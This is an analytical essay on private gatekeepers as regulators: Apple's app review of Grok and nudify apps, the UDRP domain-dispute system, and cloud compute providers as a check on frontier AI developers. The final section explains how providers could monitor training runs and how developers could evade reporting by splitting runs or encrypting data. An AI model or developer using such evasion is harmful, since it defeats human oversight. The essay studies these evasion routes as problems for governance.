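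Apple does not always remove small developers, though. When San Francisco complained about eight apps in July 2026, Apple removed three and began closing their developers' accounts, but gave four others a chance to fix their violations (Apple's statement is in 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*). Apple may consider an app's purpose as well as its developer's size. A chatbot can still be useful after losing one function, but an app made only to undress people can't. That would explain most of Apple's decisions, but not why it gave Parler, a general social network, only a day. Apple could answer the charge of favouritism by publishing how long it gives each developer to respond.

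The earlier model of compliance, without a fine, helps explain why xAI gave in and why it might later relax its safeguards. In January the images were all over X, so p, the chance of detection, was close to 1. Suppose better safeguards cost xAI $5 million a year and access to iPhones was worth $200 million. A 2.5 percent chance of removal after detection would then have been enough to make the safeguards worthwhile. If abusers later keep their images off X and p falls to 0.1, the chance of removal after detection has to reach 25 percent to have the same effect.

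Because Apple made its threat in private, outsiders could not help keep p high. Women who had found fake pictures of themselves did not know that Apple was judging a fix, so they could not tell Apple whether it had worked. Other developers could not learn from the case what standard they would have to meet.

### Smaller apps and the stores that sold them

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or a pornographic video. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American watchdog group, looked for them in Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026. The table's January figures come from Outlook Business' *Apple, Google Under Fire for Hosting AI Apps*, the April figures from PetaPixel's *Apple and Google Direct Users to AI ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), and the October figures from TTP's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026).

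| Month in 2026 | Apps found | Total downloads | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47 on the App Store, 55 on Google Play | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | 18 on the App Store, 20 on Google Play | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The October totals are a poor guide to how many people made sexual images. TTP's search terms that month included general ones for photo editors and video generators, and many people probably downloaded those apps for innocent reasons. The investigations do show that apps both companies had banned were easy to find.

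The stores also helped people find nudify apps. In April, TTP reported in *Dangerous by Design* that the stores' search boxes suggested further search terms for these apps, and that both companies ran advertisements for them. 404 Media reported that an advertisement for a nudify app was the top result in three App Store searches. Apple sells and places all the advertising in its store, so it was earning money from apps its own reviewers should have rejected. After TTP and Bloomberg News shared the findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

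For the October study, TTP set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old American boy, two in each store, one with parental controls and one without. It downloaded the first 15 results of every search and tested them with AI-generated photos of fictional women. Both stores blocked the most obvious search terms, but each account could still download dozens of nudify apps. The parental controls failed because they depend on age ratings, which both companies base on developers' descriptions of their own apps. Apple's privacy labels have the same weakness. Apps already installed on the test phones also kept working after Apple and Google removed them from their stores.

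The people in the photographs have not signed the contract and may never have used the app. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), sent on 1 April, mentions a middle school where fake nudes of pupils had circulated. One pupil there told reporters that classmates were scared to come to school.

In May, a coalition of 55 organisations, including EPIC (2026), a privacy group with no connection to Epic Games, asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. In mid-July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 face-swapping apps, eight on the App Store and five on Google Play. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) reported that he gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers.

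Chiu based his case on payments rather than poor moderation. His office argued that the companies were effectively "aiding and abetting" the sale of explicit deepfakes by taking a share of in-app purchases, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). That share can reach 30 percent, according to Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies*. If all the revenue of the apps in TTP's April study had come through the stores at that rate, Apple and Google would have earned about $37 million combined. Under Chiu's argument, the commission that gives a store a reason to keep an app also exposes the store to legal risk. Both companies told reporters that they had removed some of the apps Chiu named (ChannelNews' *Apple and Google Face Demand to Remove AI ‘Nudify’ Apps*).

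The tools that make sexual deepfakes also have lawful uses, so a simple ban on the technology would not solve the problem. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that software for replacing part of an image is now standard in photo editing services and can also remove clothes. A store therefore has to judge an app's safeguards, which are often missing. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng identified 420 AI face-swap apps and tested 155 of them. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, reports that 109 of the 155, or 70 percent, produced a nude image in all four of the researchers' tests.

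### Apple's October rules

Apple revised its guidelines on 16 October 2026, three days after TTP asked it to comment on the October study. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) discusses the change alongside a year of reports about harmful apps in the store.

The first change was to Guideline 1.2, the weak flow-down clause that makes developers police their users' content. It now explicitly covers non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI. Developers must actively prevent such images and remove any that appear, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026). A developer that rents its image model from another company will have to filter the results itself or get that company to do so, which could extend the rule to the model's supplier.

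A developer risks removal under this guideline if it fails to fix violations after Apple notifies it (Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*). Smaller developers can now point to a written rule that provides for roughly the same warning and chance to improve that xAI got in January.

Apple is harsher on deception. Under a new guideline, 2.5.19, it can remove an app and expel the developer from its developer programme if the developer misstates the app's purpose during review and switches on a harmful function after approval.

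Apple acknowledged in its announcement that its rules already prohibited nudify apps and hidden features. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026), a software developer's blog post, cited this to argue that app review cannot stop developers who change an app after approval, however Apple words the ban. The criticism is mostly right, since a clearer rule does not help reviewers find a function that a developer has hidden. The new wording may still help with honest developers, who now know that they must prevent these images and not just respond to complaints. It also makes it easier for Apple to justify closing an account.

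### Approval of software that can change

On 2 November, news outlets reported on a network of hundreds of apps that hid tools for making sexual deepfakes behind ordinary functions. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, published the original investigation as *Advertised by Design*. Bouchaud began with a Google Play app for trying out hairstyles and outfits, and found that it showed some users a photo editor and others a tool for making sexual images.

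林 reports that AI Forensics identified 444 app records by tracing connections between apps, websites and advertisements. On 11 September, 27 of the apps were available on Google Play and 21 on the App Store. Gangwar (2026) adds in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the investigators traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. A network that keeps publishing new apps can lose little each time one is removed.

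Apple removed 19 apps only after journalists sent it the web addresses that the network used, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026). Google had removed most of the network's apps from its store before journalists asked about them. The network also depended on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to bring in customers. AI Forensics found more than 84,000 advertisements since January that fitted the network's pattern. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. An advertising company can therefore be a second chokepoint when an app gets past the store.

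Apple said that the apps had followed its rules during review, and that the developers had later changed the web content the apps loaded. If so, the reviewers missed nothing in the version they saw, but the most important part of the software was on someone else's server, where the developer could replace it without sending Apple an update.

Grok creates the same difficulty without any deception. In its statement after the NBC report, X listed frequent model updates, prompt filters and continuous monitoring among xAI's safeguards. xAI can strengthen or weaken all of these on its servers without changing the app on the customer's phone. Apple's approval in January therefore applied to Grok as it behaved then. By contrast, a calculator that works entirely on the phone will do next month what it did during review unless the developer submits a new version.

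AI models are also hard to check even on a single day, because they may refuse a request many times and then comply. If a model produces a forbidden image on a fraction q of abusive prompts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that a reviewer who tries n prompts sees no violation is

(1 − q)^n

If 1 percent of abusive prompts produce a forbidden image, a reviewer who tries 50 has a 61 percent chance of finding nothing. The reviewer needs about 300 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one forbidden image, or about 3,000 if the rate is 0.1 percent. At 100,000 abusive prompts a day, users would produce 1,000 forbidden images at the higher rate and 100 at the lower.

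The store also has to repeat the test, because adding prompts does not help catch changes made to the model afterwards. With monthly checks, a harmful change made at a random time will go unnoticed for about 15 days on average, even if every check is perfect. With weekly checks, the average is three and a half days.

Apple could not test every app in its store this way, but it could test the apps that edit pictures of people. Testing the 420 face-swap apps in the study by Daffalla and colleagues with 300 prompts each would take 126,000 prompts a month, and software could run most of them. The testers could use AI-generated photos of adults who do not exist, as TTP did. They would also need accounts that developers cannot tell apart from customers' accounts, or apps built to deceive reviewers would pass every month.

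## Domain name disputes under the UDRP

Whoever registers a domain name first gets it, usually for a few dollars a year, and nobody checks whether it matches a trademark. In 1994 the journalist Joshua Quittner registered mcdonalds.com and teased the company about it in *Wired* magazine. Mueller's *Rough Justice* describes speculators who registered trademarks as domain names and offered to sell them to the trademark owners, businesses that registered their competitors' names, and people who registered misspellings of popular sites to earn advertising money from lost visitors. These practices became known as cybersquatting.

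Trademark owners in turn took names from people with a fair claim to them, a practice Mueller calls reverse domain name hijacking. Until 1999 Network Solutions had a monopoly on selling .com names, and it would suspend a name at a trademark owner's request just because the name matched the trademark. A computer consultant called Prince spent nearly $300,000 defending prince.com against a maker of sports equipment.

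Lawsuits were slow, and a judgment was hard to enforce when the other side lived abroad. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce created the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit, to coordinate the domain name system. The US government also called on the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, to recommend a uniform way to settle trademark disputes over domain names. WIPO held nearly 20 consultations, according to *Review of the Uniform Dispute Resolution Procedure (UDRP)*, a briefing for the committee of governments that advises ICANN (GAC), and published its report in April 1999. *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services* (Kesan and Gallo, 2005) calls that report the blueprint for the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), which ICANN adopted that October.

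### A rule that outsiders can invoke

ICANN accredits registrars, the companies that sell domain names, only if they adopt the UDRP and include it in their contract with everyone who registers a name. A registrant therefore cannot avoid the policy by changing registrars. These requirements cover .com and all other generic endings, and nearly 100 country-code endings use the UDRP or a version of it.

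The card networks' contracts give cardholders no way to enforce the security standard, but the UDRP lets trademark owners bring a case without having signed anything with the registrant, the registrar or ICANN. No other outsiders can do this, so if someone loses money to a fake bank site, the bank can file a complaint but the victim cannot.

ICANN leaves the cases to five approved providers, which appoint panels of one or three people, mostly lawyers and former judges. The largest study of the policy is *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, which Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026. It found that WIPO, the agency that drafted the policy, received 60 percent of all complaints up to August 2024, and that Forum, an American arbitration company, received another 33 percent.

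### What a complainant must prove

A complainant has to prove three things:

1. The domain name is the same as the complainant's trademark or confusingly similar to it.
2. The registrant has no right to the name and no legitimate interest in it.
3. The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is also using it in bad faith.

The policy gives four examples of bad faith. The first is buying a name mainly to sell it at a profit to the trademark owner or one of the owner's competitors. The second is buying it to keep the owner from using it, if the registrant has a pattern of doing this. The other two are trying to disrupt a competitor's business and trying to attract customers who mistake the site for the trademark owner's.

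A case over quobly.com shows how much can depend on the word "and" in the third requirement. Brown (2026) explains in *Can bad faith travel backward in time in a UDRP case?* that the registrant first used the name in 2014 for a project on inspirational quotes. The registration lapsed twice, and the registrant last bought the name back in September 2022. The complainant, a French company, was founded that November and took the name Quobly in 2023. In 2024 the registrant offered the company the name and later asked for $150,000.

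The three panelists agreed on the dates but drew different conclusions from them. One found that the registrant had used the name in bad faith but could not have registered it in bad faith. Another found no bad faith and thought the complaint was an abuse. The third would have given the company the name. The complaint failed by two votes to one. With a single panelist, the result would have depended on which of the three the provider picked.

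### From complaint to transfer

Suppose a bank finds a copy of its login page at a domain name that adds the word "secure" to its trademark. Most disputed names combine a trademark with another term. The bank chooses a provider, pays the fee and files a complaint. The provider asks the registrar to lock the name so that its ownership cannot change, and to confirm within two business days who registered it.

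The provider then notifies the registrant, who has 20 days to respond. If the bank asked for one panelist, the registrant can insist on three but must share the higher cost. The provider chooses a single panelist itself. For a panel of three, each side suggests candidates, which gives the registrant some influence over who decides. The panel normally works from documents, without a hearing, and should decide within 14 days of its appointment.

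If the bank wins, the registrar must wait ten business days before it transfers the name to the bank or cancels it, as the panel ordered. The registrant can block either outcome by going to court in that time.

Delays can occur at every stage. Since January 2020, registrars have confirmed the registrant's details late in about 7 percent of cases. WIPO met the deadline for appointing a single panelist 11 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Forum. Half of WIPO's late appointments missed the deadline by a week or less. Most panelists decided on time, but some took up to 31 extra days.

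Providers do not record when registrars transfer the names, so Adjibi and colleagues looked for the day a name moved to different name servers, the computers that direct visitors to a site. For the 25,936 names where they could find this date, the median was 24 business days after the decision, including the ten-day wait. ICANN suggests that most cases finish within 55 days, though Adjibi and colleagues cite research that nearly half take longer. If a case took 55 days and the transfer another 24 business days, a fake login page could stay up for about three months after the complaint. The lock does not take the site down, so the bank would also have to ask the hosting company to do that.

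The researchers are especially worried about the 5,678 names that at least one security scanner had flagged as malicious before the decision. Registrars took more than 24 business days to transfer nearly half of these names, and up to 80 for some. The median for all names was 24 business days, so registrars transferred the flagged names at about the usual speed.

### Why the remedy nearly enforces itself

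The decision takes effect without any action by the losing registrant, because the registrar controls the record of who holds the name and can change it no matter where the registrant lives. The winner of a court judgment may still have to find a foreign defendant and ask a second court for help enforcing it. Kesan and Gallo describe enforcement under the UDRP as almost perfect, because only ICANN manages the main domain name system.

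Registrars also have a strong reason to cooperate. Changing a record costs them little, while losing accreditation would end their business in generic domain names, so refusing isn't worth even a slight risk of losing it. ICANN has terminated some registrars' accreditation, for reasons that include failing to carry out panel decisions.

The threat is less effective against delay. The policy sets no deadline for the transfer after the ten-day wait, so a slow registrar may not have broken any rule. Adjibi and colleagues suggest paying registrars that act quickly and reconsidering the accreditation of persistently late ones. A fixed deadline would be simpler, and ICANN could check compliance with the same name server records the researchers used.

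The remedy does little to deter cybersquatters, because a panel cannot fine them or award damages. Suppose a squatter pays $20 for each name and asks $2,000 for it. The researchers estimate that a complainant with a lawyer spends an average of $4,592 on a case, so some trademark owners will find it cheaper to buy the name. The squatter breaks even by selling one name in a hundred. The offer to sell is evidence of bad faith, but a squatter who loses the case loses only the name.

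This may explain why some people keep registering domain names that lead to disputes. Adjibi and colleagues found 446 registrants who had each faced at least ten disputes, and 279 of them had lost every one. Together the 446 accounted for nearly 14 percent of the cases.

### Who wins, and at what cost

The study used a language model to extract names, dates and other details from 90,153 English-language decisions issued between December 1999 and August 2024. The model's accuracy score averaged 79 out of 100, so the researchers used only the details that it extracted fairly reliably for each provider. They estimate that complainants won 91.87 percent of cases from 2013 to 2020, close to ICANN's figure of 93 percent.

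A high win rate for complainants does not prove bias, since the UDRP exists for clear cases and complainants pay to file. Kesan and Gallo recount that the International Trademark Association (INTA), which represents trademark owners, made this point against early critics. INTA argued that litigation, unlike a coin toss, should not be expected to produce an even split. Many registrants also default, meaning they never respond, perhaps because they know they would lose or because the name isn't worth the trouble.

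The win rate varies with the registrant's response and the size of the panel.

| | One panelist | Three panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant defaults | Above 95% at most providers | Above 70% at most providers |
| Registrant responds | Above 70% at four providers, 63% at the fifth | Below 50% at most providers |

Complainants' lower win rate before three-member panels may partly reflect which cases those panels hear. Registrants are more likely to ask for three panelists when they have a good defence. When a registrant defaults, the complainant must have chosen the larger panel, and the lower win rate in those cases suggests that complainants also choose three panelists when they are unsure of winning. Some of the difference may still come from larger panels being fairer to registrants, or at least harder on complainants. A provider could measure this effect by assigning one or three panelists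 at random to a sample of cases and paying the extra cost.

Kesan and Gallo report early figures from the legal scholar Michael Geist that showed a similar gap. At WIPO, complainants won 83 percent of cases before one panelist and 62 percent before three. Geist wanted three panelists in every case, partly because a provider has much less control over who sits on a larger panel. Kesan and Gallo found that larger panels were just as efficient, and Adjibi and colleagues found that they took only about a week longer. The main objection is cost. In 2005, WIPO charged $1,500 for one panelist and $4,000 for three in a case involving one to five domain names.

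Complainants with a lawyer spent an estimated average of $4,592 per case, based on the providers' current fees plus a flat $3,000 for legal work, the median price at six law firms. Complainants without a lawyer spent about $1,720. Court is far more expensive. Adjibi and colleagues found that legal fees of around $100,000 were common when a party sued after losing a UDRP case.

According to the study, many complainants could also have saved money by registering the names first. Complainants spent about $95 million disputing names identical to their trademarks, while registering those names would have cost about $450,000. This comparison relies on hindsight, because a company does not know in advance which names a squatter will choose. The disputed names in the study had 463 different endings. At $20 each, registering one trademark under all of them would cost $9,260 a year, more than the cost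 of two UDRP cases with a lawyer. Registering only the most popular endings makes more sense, since most disputes involve .com, .net or .org.

Most complainants file only once. The 0.29 percent who have filed more than a hundred complaints account for 23 percent of all cases, and most of these complainants are very large companies. They and their lawyers know the providers and panelists well, whereas the typical registrant faces a single dispute and may never have heard of the UDRP beforehand.

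### When the complainant is the abuser

A panel can find reverse domain name hijacking if it thinks the complaint was made in bad faith. Panels did so in 596 of the cases that Adjibi and colleagues studied, or about 0.7 percent. Of these, 490 concerned names identical to a trademark. In 351 cases the complainant had no evidence that the registrant had registered the name in bad faith. In 290 the complainant acquired its trademark long after the name was registered, and in 169 it had tried to buy the name and failed. A case could fall into more than one of these groups.

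The oldest name in Mueller's data was magic.com, which its holder registered in 1989, years before a software company claimed "magic" as a trademark. The holder won after spending more than $1,000 to have three panelists instead of one. Such complaints continue. CircleID's *Older Than the Trademark* describes three findings of reverse domain name hijacking in 2026, all over names that were older than the complainant's trademark rights.

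A finding of hijacking carries no penalty beyond embarrassment, and the registrant cannot recover any costs. Suppose a company wants a name worth $50,000 and a case costs $4,592. If it cares only about money, filing is worthwhile whenever its chance of winning exceeds about 9 percent. A weak claim could easily meet that test, especially if the registrant might default. Ordering hijackers to pay the registrant's legal fees would raise the threshold, though a registrant who defaults has no fees to recover.

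The count of 596 probably understates the problem. Panels have no guidelines on when to make the finding, and a registrant gains little by arguing for it. Other registrants give up their names when they receive a threatening letter, so those disputes never become cases. The lawyer Philip Corwin, in CircleID's *UDRP Review Is a Test of the MSM*, considers these letters a benefit of the policy because they recover infringing names without a dispute. Adjibi and colleagues think they can let bullying go unseen. Both views are plausible, but nobody collects the letters, so their effect is unknown.

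### Whether complainants shop for a friendly provider

Merchants choose their own security assessors, but under the UDRP the complainant chooses the dispute-resolution provider and usually pays the whole fee, which gives the provider a commercial reason to favour complainants over registrants. Choosing a provider in the hope of a favourable decision is called forum shopping.

Mueller found signs of it in the first year. The table gives each provider's share of cases up to October 2000, and its results and speed in the first 621 decisions. The National Arbitration Forum is now called Forum.

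| Provider | Share of cases | Complainants who lost | Average time | Fee for one name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 61% | 18% | 45 days | $1,000 |
| National Arbitration Forum | 31% | 19% | 37 days | $750 |
| eResolution | 7% | 49% | 55 days | $750 |

Complainants avoided eResolution, a Canadian provider, even though it was among the cheapest. Using a statistical model, Mueller found that eResolution's decisions were a stronger factor than its slowness. eResolution stopped taking cases in November 2001, and critics saw its closure as proof that a provider could not rule for registrants and stay in business.

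INTA replied that eResolution might have failed for unrelated reasons, and that complainants may choose a provider for its quality, reputation or cost. The evidence on eResolution is thin, since it had decided only 49 of the 621 cases. Complainants lost more often there by a margin that is unlikely to be chance, but their cases could have been weaker. Mueller's own figures also show that nationality mattered in the choice between the two leading providers, as 77 percent of complainants from outside the United States went to WIPO.

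Kesan and Gallo tested whether complainants care more about speed. They used a standard model of consumer choice, which in simplified form is

P(j) = exp(U_j) ÷ Σ exp(U_k), with U_j = a × w_j − b × ln(d_j)

Here P(j) is the chance that a complainant chooses provider j, and the sum covers all the providers. For each provider, w is the share of cases that complainants win, and d is the average number of days a case takes. The weights a and b measure how much complainants care about winning and about speed.

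For illustration, let a be 4 and b be 2. Complainants win 95 percent of their cases at provider A and 85 percent at provider B. If the providers are equally fast, A gets about 60 percent of the cases. If A takes 60 days and B takes 40, B gets about 60 percent, even though complainants are more likely to lose there.

Kesan and Gallo concluded that speed mattered at least as much as bias. This weakens the case against the providers, but speed and bias are hard to separate. Mueller pointed out that giving registrants time to respond and weighing the evidence carefully makes a provider slower. A complainant who wants a fast decision may therefore end up with a provider that favours complainants.

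Adjibi and colleagues looked at the law firms that file complaints, because they appear far more often than any single complainant. Firms that kept alternating between providers filed nearly half of the 79,385 disputes with a lawyer or other representative. The researchers built a model for each of 291 such firms to predict which provider it would choose. For 169 of them, which had handled 26,622 disputes, the predicted chance of choosing a provider rose with the firm's past win rate there.

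Another 62 firms in the study moved all their business to a different provider straight after a loss. Their 355 disputes bring the total to 26,977, which is 34 percent of the disputes with a representative and 30 percent of all the disputes studied.

The estimate for the alternating firms is less reliable than it appears. The model already used each firm's recent win rate as an input, so the correlation between win rates and the model's predictions is not independent evidence. The average correlation among the 169 firms was 0.35, so win rates account for only about 12 percent of the variation in the predictions. The total also includes every dispute these firms filed, even those for which they would have chosen the same provider anyway.

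A high win rate can also come from clear cases. A firm might send its simplest cases to Forum because Forum appoints panels more quickly, and win nearly all of them. The model would then link Forum's high win rate to the firm's choice, although the firm chose Forum for speed. A better test would use only cases of similar difficulty and measure how much worse the model's predictions became when win rates were removed.

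The evidence on firms that switched is better. Of the 218 that did, 62, or 28 percent, left after a loss. Complainants lose about 8 percent of cases, so only about 18 firms would have left after a loss if the timing were random. Some firms do react to losing, but they handle few disputes. Adjibi and colleagues write that forum shopping may have affected "up to a third" of disputes, which is best read as a ceiling. They add that recent studies before theirs that compared providers' market shares with their win rates, as Mueller's did, were inconclusive.

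Forum shopping harms registrants only if another provider would have decided the case differently. The choice of panelist can matter as much as the choice of provider. Mueller describes a case in which an angry customer of Quirk, a car dealer, registered eight names, including quirkautos.com, and used them to criticise the business. The dealer filed three complaints with the same provider, which assigned each to a different panelist. Two awarded the names to the dealer, while the third ruled that the site was protected speech.

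The panelists' outside work could also bias them, since many are trademark lawyers. Adjibi and colleagues checked the 20 most active panelists at each provider. They found only nine disputes in which a panelist ruled on a complaint from a company that the panelist's law firm later represented, on average three years afterward. This suggests that direct conflicts of interest are rare among these panelists, but it doesn't rule out a general sympathy for trademark owners.

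Random assignment would end forum shopping and show whether providers decide similar cases differently. Mueller opposed it because even slow or expensive providers would get cases. Mueller proposed letting registrars choose the provider instead, because registrars serve both trademark owners and ordinary registrants. But a registrar could attract squatters by choosing a lenient provider. Random assignment with minimum standards for speed and price seems safer, although someone would have to enforce those standards.

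### Courts and ICANN as a check on panels

Either side can take a dispute to court before or after a panel decides it. In the United States, a registrant who has lost a name can sue under the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act, and the judge considers the matter afresh. David Dent did so after losing to the sportswear company Lotto Sport Italia in a UDRP case that began in 2016. The federal court in Arizona ruled for Dent and in 2021 awarded him $236,752 in legal fees.

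The size of the award shows why few registrants follow Dent's example. Someone with a domain name worth $5,000 cannot sensibly risk a lawsuit that may cost $100,000 and last for years. Corwin points out that some countries have no law under which a registrant could sue, and considers adding an appeals process to the UDRP the most valuable reform. Appeals could also make decisions more consistent between providers, though they would make disputes slower and more expensive.

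Another gap arises when the complainant is an intergovernmental organisation, which may be immune from lawsuits. ICANN is preparing an arbitration procedure to replace the court in these cases. Under its *Proposed Implementation of the IGO-INGO Curative Rights Policy Recommendations*, a registrant may ask for arbitration before the panel has ruled, but the organisation can refuse at that stage.

ICANN has less control over the providers, which appoint the panels, than over registrars. It approves providers, but they are outside the chain of contracts that binds registrars and registrants, so ICANN has no agreed penalties to impose when a provider ignores a duty. For example, the policy requires providers to publish the date on which a registrar will carry out a decision. When Adjibi and colleagues asked for these dates, four of the five providers replied that they do not track them, and the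 fifth did not answer.

### A review that has yet to begin

ICANN committed to reviewing the UDRP in 2011. In March 2016 its GNSO Council, which manages policy for generic domain names, approved a plan to review all the procedures that protect trademarks. The UDRP was then the only ICANN policy of its type that had never been reviewed, according to CircleID's *Charter Approved to Review All Rights Protections Mechanisms in All Generic TLDs* (2016). The Council decided to review the newer procedures first and leave the UDRP for a second phase.

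ICANN approved the recommendations from the first phase in January 2022 but was still putting some of them into effect in 2026. The GNSO Council postponed the second phase by 18 months in 2023 and by six months in October 2024. In May 2025 it adopted another six-month delay so that it could prioritize its workload (GNSO Council, 2025). Its advisers also wanted data on the cases filed since 2012. Adjibi and colleagues have since published a dataset that covers most of that period.

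WIPO carried out its own review without waiting for ICANN. It worked with the Internet Commerce Association, which represents people who invest in domain names, and published the final report in December 2025. The project team concluded that the policy generally works well and does not need a complete rewrite. WIPO and the association often oppose each other in UDRP cases, so their agreement carries some weight. The team also sorted more than two dozen topics, including appeals, free speech and making the loser pay, by how likely ICANN's members were to agree on a change.

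Trademark lawyers welcomed the report. Noesen, who co-wrote an article on it for ECTA, a European trademark association, ranks the UDRP among the most successful alternatives to court ever created, with more than 125,000 cases. But WIPO earns fees from the system it reviewed, and domain investors are unusual registrants because they profit from high resale prices. The team also consulted academics and civil society groups, but someone who owns a single domain name and has never heard of ICANN had little chance to influence the result.

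Corwin helped found the investors' association and later co-chaired the first phase of ICANN's review. He considers the report useful but argues that ICANN must still do the work itself, because WIPO and the association have no authority to change the policy. He says the delay arose because ICANN's members found the first phase exhausting and have other priorities, and because some trademark owners fear that a review would weaken the policy. Registrars may not be eager either, because the UDRP protects them from lawsuits over their customers' names. At a meeting of registrars and similar companies in April 2026, none of their representatives would join a panel on the review.

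ICANN changes such policies by broad consensus among groups with different interests. This makes capture through a sudden rule change unlikely, but it also lets any group satisfied with the current rules delay improvements. A planning paper that the GNSO Council (2026) discussed in February gave the review high priority and suggested keeping it as narrow as possible. By June the Council had not started work on a new charter or set a start date for the review.

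## Compute contracts as a hold on AI developers

A domain registrar that loses its accreditation cannot sell .com names. Frontier AI developers need no accreditation, but many rent the computing power, or compute, that they use to train and run their models, because data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips are so expensive to build. Access to rented compute is therefore the closest equivalent in frontier AI to a registrar's accreditation.

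According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much its own customers buy. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated from Anthropic's filings that the company spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

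No single compute provider has the hold over Anthropic that Apple has over iPhone developers, because Anthropic has four large suppliers and would still have three if one dropped it. Compute providers also don't share a list of dropped customers, as acquirers do through MATCH. But chips are scarce, so a developer that lost a big supplier might wait months for a replacement.

### Four jobs for a provider

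The idea of using cloud providers to police AI developers goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposed four roles for them. Providers would act as securers, protecting models from theft and attack; as record keepers, logging how much compute each customer uses; as verifiers, checking who their customers are and whether their activities match what they have reported; and as enforcers, limiting or cutting off customers that break the rules. Airlines already do similar work when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

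Heim and colleagues want the law to impose these duties, alongside the rules that apply to developers directly. With contracts alone, a developer whose provider demands expensive safety tests before a training run can switch to a competitor that doesn't. A law that binds every provider in a country removes that option within the country. It also lets a legislature, rather than a cloud company's lawyers, decide what counts as dangerous.

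An American executive order of October 2023 called for cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues proposed extending this reporting to American customers, then adding verification and enforcement. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for the order in January 2024, but the Trump administration revoked the order a year later.

### What a provider can observe

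Providers learn a good deal just from billing. They know who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and they can collect basic data on how hard the chips work. From this they can estimate the size of a job:

total operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

For example, a customer might run 100,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and works at 40 percent of capacity, the total is about 2 × 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably also tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one.

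Developers could hide some of this by splitting a training run across providers. Suppose a provider had to report any training run above 10^26 operations. The run in the example would qualify, but if the developer trained the model in three equal stages at three providers, each would see a job of about 0.7 × 10^26 operations and report nothing. The providers would have to pool their records to detect the full run. Heim and colleagues list evasion among the problems that still need research.

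A compute provider can learn little about how dangerous a model will be from the size of the job that trains it. Of two training runs of the same size, one can produce a harmless model and the other a model that helps people break into computer networks. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider cannot find out what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer carried out a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Even with that access, someone would have to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

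Customers can also prevent their cloud provider from seeing their data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in a Harvard law journal, describes the protections that the largest cloud companies offer. Amazon and Microsoft both let customers hold their own encryption keys, so that neither company can read the stored data. Both also sell confidential computing, which isolates data in the hardware while the chips process it. Microsoft cannot see the unencrypted data when a customer turns this on, and Amazon designed its version so that its own staff have no access, even for maintenance. Google encrypts stored content by default and leaves customers responsible for their own data.

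This puts two of the four jobs in conflict. A developer that fears theft of its model will want these protections, but the better a provider secures the model, the less it can verify. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove facts about a training run without revealing the data behind them, though this needs more research.

The US Constitution also limits what the government can demand from compute providers. Lu argues that forcing providers to hand over encrypted data could violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Forcing them to write decryption software would probably violate the First Amendment, because it would compel them to express something in code. The government can more safely demand objective figures that providers already have, such as the length of a training run. The 2024 draft rule went further by covering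 models that could aid cyberattacks, but it did not explain how anyone would identify them.

These limits give private contracts an advantage. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, and Lu notes that a provider may count as the government's agent if it has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers. A provider that monitors customers for its own reasons, under terms they clearly accepted, could therefore look further into a developer's work than one acting on the legal duties that Heim and colleagues prefer. But it would first have to give up some of the privacy promises that help it win customers.

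### The SpaceX lease

One provider, SpaceX, has publicly claimed the right to cut off a frontier developer over safety. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX took over Elon Musk's xAI in February and so also makes Grok, a competitor to Claude.

Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that take the right steps to ensure AI is good for humanity. He added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (Willison (2026), *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). The press release did not include this condition, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that it was unclear whether the contract did.

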